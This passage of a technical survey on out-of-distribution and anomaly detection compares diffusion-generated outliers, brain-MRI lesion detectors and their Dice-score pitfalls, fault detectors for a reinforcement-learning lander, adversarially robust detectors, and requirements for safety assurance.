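| NCIS | 93.3% | 33.9% | 87.2% |
| GOOD, energy score only | 92.8% | 30.8% | 87.2% |
| GOOD, combined score | 96.3% | 17.7% | 87.2% |

The diffusion methods performed far better than the GAN, which made both detection and classification worse. But even with 100,000 generated images, Dream-OOD's AUROC was only 0.4 points higher than ReAct's.

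The combined score accounts for most of GOOD's lead. Using only one kind of guidance to make the outliers gave a miss rate of 32% to 33%, and using both lowered it to 30.8%. The further fall to 17.7% came from changing the score at test time to

$$S(x) = w\,D(x) + (1-w)\,\hat{E}(x), \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}} \Vert q_{\text{ID}})}$$

Here $D$ is the feature distance and $\hat{E}$ is the energy rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weight $w$ depends on how much the distribution of feature distances in the test set, $q_{\text{test}}$, differs from that in held-out ID data. The detector therefore needs a whole batch of test inputs before it can score any of them, and the experiments use a separate weight for each OOD dataset. A detector in use would receive a mixture of ID inputs and various outliers, one at a time. The energy-only result is the fairer comparison, and by that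 measure GOOD misses fewer outliers than NCIS but has a slightly lower AUROC.

Textures were difficult for all the methods that generate outlier images. Dream-OOD missed 54% of texture images and GOOD missed 20%, even with the combined score, while NPOS missed only 9%. The GOOD paper explains that texture images are easy to recognise from their features, but that Stable Diffusion has trouble generating outliers with similar features.

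With CIFAR-100 as ID, GOOD reached an AUROC of 94.7% using a version of Stable Diffusion that generates 128×128-pixel images, against 93.3% using one that generates 512×512-pixel images. More detail is of little use when the classifier's input is only 32×32 pixels. With the 128×128 version, GOOD missed 0.07% of the scenes in iSUN and 6% of the shrunken LSUN scenes, but 55% of those in Places365. Since all three datasets contain photographs of scenes, these differences again look more like a response to resizing than to what the photographs show.

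### Outliers written by language models

Large language models can write outliers for text classifiers, which early GANs could not do. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, tested this on nine pairs of datasets. The tasks included detecting toxic comments, classifying sentiment, and training reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. They report much lower false positive rates than earlier methods, sometimes zero, and high accuracy on the ID task.

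One of Du and colleagues' difficulties does not arise with text, because a language model can write about a subject from a short instruction. But someone has to choose the instruction. If it describes the outliers that the detector will encounter, training on the generated text gives the detector information about them, much as training on a suitable collection of real texts would.

### Is a web-trained generator outlier exposure by another route?

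Dream-OOD and GOOD train the classifier on no real outliers, but Stable Diffusion was trained on 5 billion captioned images scraped from the web. These almost certainly include many plants, scenes and textures like those in the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues' outliers for CIFAR also came from the web. In both cases, real images from outside the ID data influence what the classifier learns, but Dream-OOD and GOOD use them indirectly, through the images Stable Diffusion generates.

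One of GOOD's experiments shows how this can happen. It trained a classifier on five CIFAR-10 classes and guided a diffusion model away from them. The samples moved towards the other five classes, which the diffusion model could generate because it had been trained on all ten. GOOD's trouble with textures supports the same explanation, since the paper attributes it to what Stable Diffusion learned in training. The paper also lists dependence on the pretrained model as a limitation.

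One argument against calling this outlier exposure is that the ID data determine where the generated images lie, and nobody collects outliers or removes ID images from them. Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing only the ID data and class names, as does the thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which includes the work as a chapter. Knowledge of other classes was also not enough by itself. Generating images of 900 other ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion, the approach closest to ordinary outlier exposure, gave a lower AUROC than using no outliers.

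That last result may reflect the test more than the generator. Most of the outliers in Du and colleagues' test are far-OOD, and in the common benchmark, real photographs of other ImageNet classes also made far-OOD detection slightly worse. ATOL is stronger evidence that web data aren't necessary, since it reached 91.3% on CIFAR-100 with BigGAN, about the same as outlier exposure in that comparison.

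These methods don't use outlier exposure as it is usually defined, but they do depend on outside data. Their advantage over Lee and colleagues' GAN may therefore not come entirely from diffusion, because that GAN was trained only on the ID images. A fairer test would train two copies of the same diffusion model, one on the ID data alone and one on web images, and guide both in the same way. The dependence on outside data also matters for images that are rare on the web, such as specialised medical scans, because Stable Diffusion may have been trained on few images like the ID data or the likely outliers.

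## Where are these detectors reliable enough to use?

The strongest results come from factory inspection, where every normal image shows nearly the same thing. For example, in You and colleagues' comparison, all the detectors trained on one type of product at a time had AUROCs above 95%. A factory can also keep its camera and lighting fixed, whereas scanners differ between hospitals. Detectors for brain scans find only large lesions consistently, and detectors for control systems catch some kinds of fault much better than others.

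### Brain and chest scans

In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained reconstruction and feature-based detectors on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy brains for each of two common types of MRI. They tested the detectors on about 3,500 other scans from healthy people and from patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter hyperintensities (bright patches in the brain's white matter).

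These detectors give every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) an anomaly score, and a threshold turns the scores into a marked region. The Dice score measures how well this region overlaps the lesion that experts marked:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2T}{P + G}$$

Here $P$ is the number of voxels the detector flags, $G$ is the number in the lesion, and $T$ is the number in both. If a lesion has 100 voxels and the detector flags 100, of which 65 are correct, the Dice score is 0.65. Scores in the study ranged from about 0.03 to about 0.65.

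Disyre, a diffusion-style method that trains on artificial anomalies, performed best overall, followed by another diffusion method, ANDi. FAE, which reconstructs the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, came third. PatchCore and UniAD, two methods from industrial inspection that also use pretrained features, had trouble with small lesions.

Feature-based methods were less affected by unfamiliar scanners than reconstruction methods were. Frotscher and colleagues split the stroke scans by whether the training data included scans from the same scanner, then compared groups with similar amounts of damaged tissue. Among scans with a lot of damage, most reconstruction methods had significantly lower Dice scores on the unfamiliar scanners. The feature-based methods, except FAE, were largely unaffected.

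Detection performance depended more on lesion size than on the scanner. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a systematic review, reports Dice scores often between 0.6 and 0.8 for large lesions but frequently below 0.3 for small or scattered ones.

In healthy people, every detector falsely flagged more tissue in older brains than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. Normal ageing changes the brain's structure, and the detectors probably flagged some of these changes as disease. The better detectors generally had less of this bias.

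Most of the detectors that Frotscher and colleagues tested had almost the same average Dice score whether they were trained on 92 scans or nearly 3,000. The researchers conclude that the main limit is the algorithms, not the amount of data. The result also fits the earlier account of diversity, because a small training set may be enough when the normal data vary little.

The published scores still depend on having some outliers. Frotscher and colleagues set each threshold using validation scans that included every type of lesion in the test, so a hospital with only healthy scans couldn't set its threshold the same way.

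Results on chest X-rays have been weaker than on brain scans, as in Cai and colleagues' comparison of code sizes.

### Showing where the anomaly is

A map of the suspected anomaly lets a radiologist or factory inspector check whether the detector flagged the right part of the image. This matters because a single score for the whole image can seem correct even when the detector flagged the wrong part.

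In *MIRTO*, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) tested four detectors on scans of 312 patients with brain tumours. Three were generative, and the fourth compared pretrained features with those of healthy scans. One diffusion model's maps were stored with their axes in a different order from the experts' markings, so the two didn't line up. This lowered the AUROC for individual voxels from 87.3% to 58.3%, but the AUROC for finding slices that contained a tumour barely changed. Slice scores can look good simply because they follow how much brain each slice contains.

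The Dice score has a blind spot of its own. Suppose that a patient's lesions have 100 voxels in total and the detector flags 100 voxels, of which 50 are correct, giving a Dice score of 0.50. One flagged cluster has 20 voxels, and four of them are the only flagged part of a small, separate lesion. Deleting the cluster raises the Dice score to

$$\frac{2 \times 46}{80 + 100} = 0.51$$

even though the detector now misses the small lesion completely. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee prove that deleting a cluster raises the score whenever the correct share of the cluster is below half the current Dice score. In this example the share is 20% and half the Dice score is 25%. In their experiments, removing unlikely clusters did reduce the share of lesions found.

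Rankings based on Dice can also depend on the threshold. One detector had a significantly higher Dice score than another at thresholds chosen on validation scans, but the advantage disappeared when both flagged the same volume of healthy tissue.

### Faults in a control system

A controller trained by reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn which action to take in each state. Detecting faults in such a system differs from detecting unusual images, because a state can look normal by itself and still be wrong given what the controller has just done.

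In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft. Its state is eight numbers, including the lander's position, speed and tilt. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes, then ran 20 test episodes for each of nine faults, introducing the fault a third of the way through each episode.

The table gives averages over the nine faults for five of the detectors. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, and an episode with no alarm counts as 334 steps.

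| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of recent steps | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | How rare the input is in normal data | 73.0% | 60.9% | 163 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 70.5% | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average | 64.9% | 74.3% | 109 |

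The autoencoder was not the best detector for any of the nine faults. PEDM did better because it predicts the next state from the current state and action, so it can detect when the lander doesn't respond as expected.

Sensor noise and missing readings were easy to detect, with AUROCs of at least 99.8% for the best detector. Delayed readings were much harder, with a best AUROC of 69.7%, because every delayed state had occurred in normal flight. The best AUROC was 63.6% for a fault that changed the lander's movement only when the controller fired the main engine.

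PEDM had the best AUROC but raised the alarm very late. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, which kept false alarms rare, but many faulty states scored below it. A builder who needs a quick warning might prefer the time-series detector despite its lower AUROC.

AUROC also depends on which steps researchers compare. A detector based on how quickly similar trajectories move apart scored 90.1% when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it, but only 53.9% when they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal episode. The detector had mostly been responding to how far the episode had progressed. Mittag and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the benchmark, and one simple environment is not enough to rank detectors for other systems.

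### Unfamiliar actions in recorded data

Reconstruction can also help while a controller is still learning. In offline reinforcement learning, the controller learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out other actions, so it may greatly overestimate the value of actions that the recordings don't contain.

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes DOSER, which trains one diffusion model on the recorded actions and another on the recorded states. DOSER adds noise to a proposed action, removes it in a single step, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the action is out-of-distribution (OOD). It sets the threshold at a percentile of the errors on the recorded data, so it needs no OOD examples to choose the threshold.

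An unfamiliar action may still be good, so DOSER predicts the state the action would lead to. DOSER penalises the action if that state is OOD or has a lower estimated value than the state reached by the best familiar action, and gives other unfamiliar actions a bonus.

On nine simulated movement tasks, controllers trained with DOSER averaged 93.2. The best earlier method in the comparison, A2PR, which uses a conditional VAE, averaged 93.0, and the best earlier diffusion method averaged 88.7. A version of DOSER that penalised every OOD action equally averaged 91.6.

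These scores measure how well the controller performs, so they are only indirect evidence about detection. In a separate test of detection on the same kinds of task, diffusion reconstruction separated OOD actions better than a conditional VAE on every dataset. However, the best percentile for the threshold was lower for recordings of very uniform behaviour than for recordings of varied behaviour, so a builder still has to choose the percentile and may need more than the recordings to do so.

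### Inputs altered on purpose

Someone may deliberately alter an input so that a detector misjudges it. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested detectors on images altered this way, changing each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range, too little to change what an image shows. Almost all the detectors did worse than chance, including several designed to resist such changes.

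The proposed defence, ATD, builds on OpenGAN and, like it, trains a discriminator on real and generated feature vectors. During training, ATD also alters the ID images to make them harder for the discriminator to classify. It does not alter the generated outliers, because the generator is already trained to make the discriminator misclassify them.

The table gives the AUROC on unaltered images and after both the ID and OOD images have been altered. The AUROC can be 0% because the alterations can completely reverse the ranking. ALOE is an earlier defence that trains on altered ID images and altered real outliers.

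| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer | 99.5% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 26.6% | 95.8% | 8.8% |
| ALOE with MSP | 84.3% | 28.7% | 70.1% | 12.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 69.3% | 87.7% | 55.3% |

ATD is a large improvement, but 69.3% is too low for a detector that has to withstand a determined attacker, and 55.3% is only slightly better than guessing. Changes designed to fool other detectors were much less effective against ATD, whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed at 86.5% or higher.

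ATD uses outlier exposure, since it trains on real photographs of food as outliers in addition to generated ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also used SVHN to choose which version of the discriminator to keep. Much of ATD's robustness comes from the network that supplies the features, which had been trained to resist altered images. With an ordinary network in its place, the AUROC under attack fell to 2.9%. Every version they compared in this experiment included the generator, so the contribution of the generated outliers is unclear.

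*An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) argues that an outlier altered to have the same code as a normal image would still have a large reconstruction error. The paper does not test this, and the argument doesn't cover changes designed to reduce the reconstruction error itself.

### What safety assurance requires

An engineer can't tell from a high AUROC how often a detector will fail at the threshold it uses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends setting a measurable requirement, such as a given false positive rate at a given true positive rate. Evidence that the detector meets the requirement can support a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. The design also has to specify what happens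 after an alarm, such as handing control to a person or continuing with reduced performance.

Without outliers to test on, a builder can check only the false alarm rate, and even that is uncertain when there are few ID examples. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee use conformal risk control, which uses example scans to set a threshold that keeps the probability of too many false positives on a new scan at or below a chosen limit. With 24 scans and a limit of 10%, the rule allows one of the 24 to exceed the permitted volume of wrongly flagged tissue. Averaged over many possible sets of 24 scans, a new scan then exceeds that volume 8% of the time, but for about three sets in ten the true rate is above 10%.

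The method can't guarantee a rate below $1/(n+1)$, which is 4% for 24 scans. Guaranteeing 1% would take at least 99 scans. The guarantee also assumes that new scans come from the same population as the examples, so it would no longer hold after a change of scanner. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee used scans of tumour patients, but scans of healthy people could support the same kind of guarantee for healthy people.

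A system can also fail on ID inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect OOD detector and measured the share of a classifier's mistakes it would catch. When the outliers came from new classes, the median share was below 93%, because the classifier also made mistakes on ID images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts. The detector caught an even smaller share when the outliers were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered images. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

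A detector would catch a far smaller share of mistakes in a system where outliers are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images come from new classes, and that the classifier is 93.7% accurate on the other 9,900, as one of Guérin and colleagues' classifiers was on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It misclassifies about 624 of the ID images and all 100 outliers. A perfect OOD detector catches only the 100 outliers, or 14% of the mistakes.

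Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend testing a detector by how many of the classifier's mistakes it catches. Six existing detectors ranked differently on this test than on OOD detection. They also found that it helps to fit the detector only on training images that the classifier gets right. For one simple detector, this raised the average share of mistakes caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in the share of its alarms that were false.
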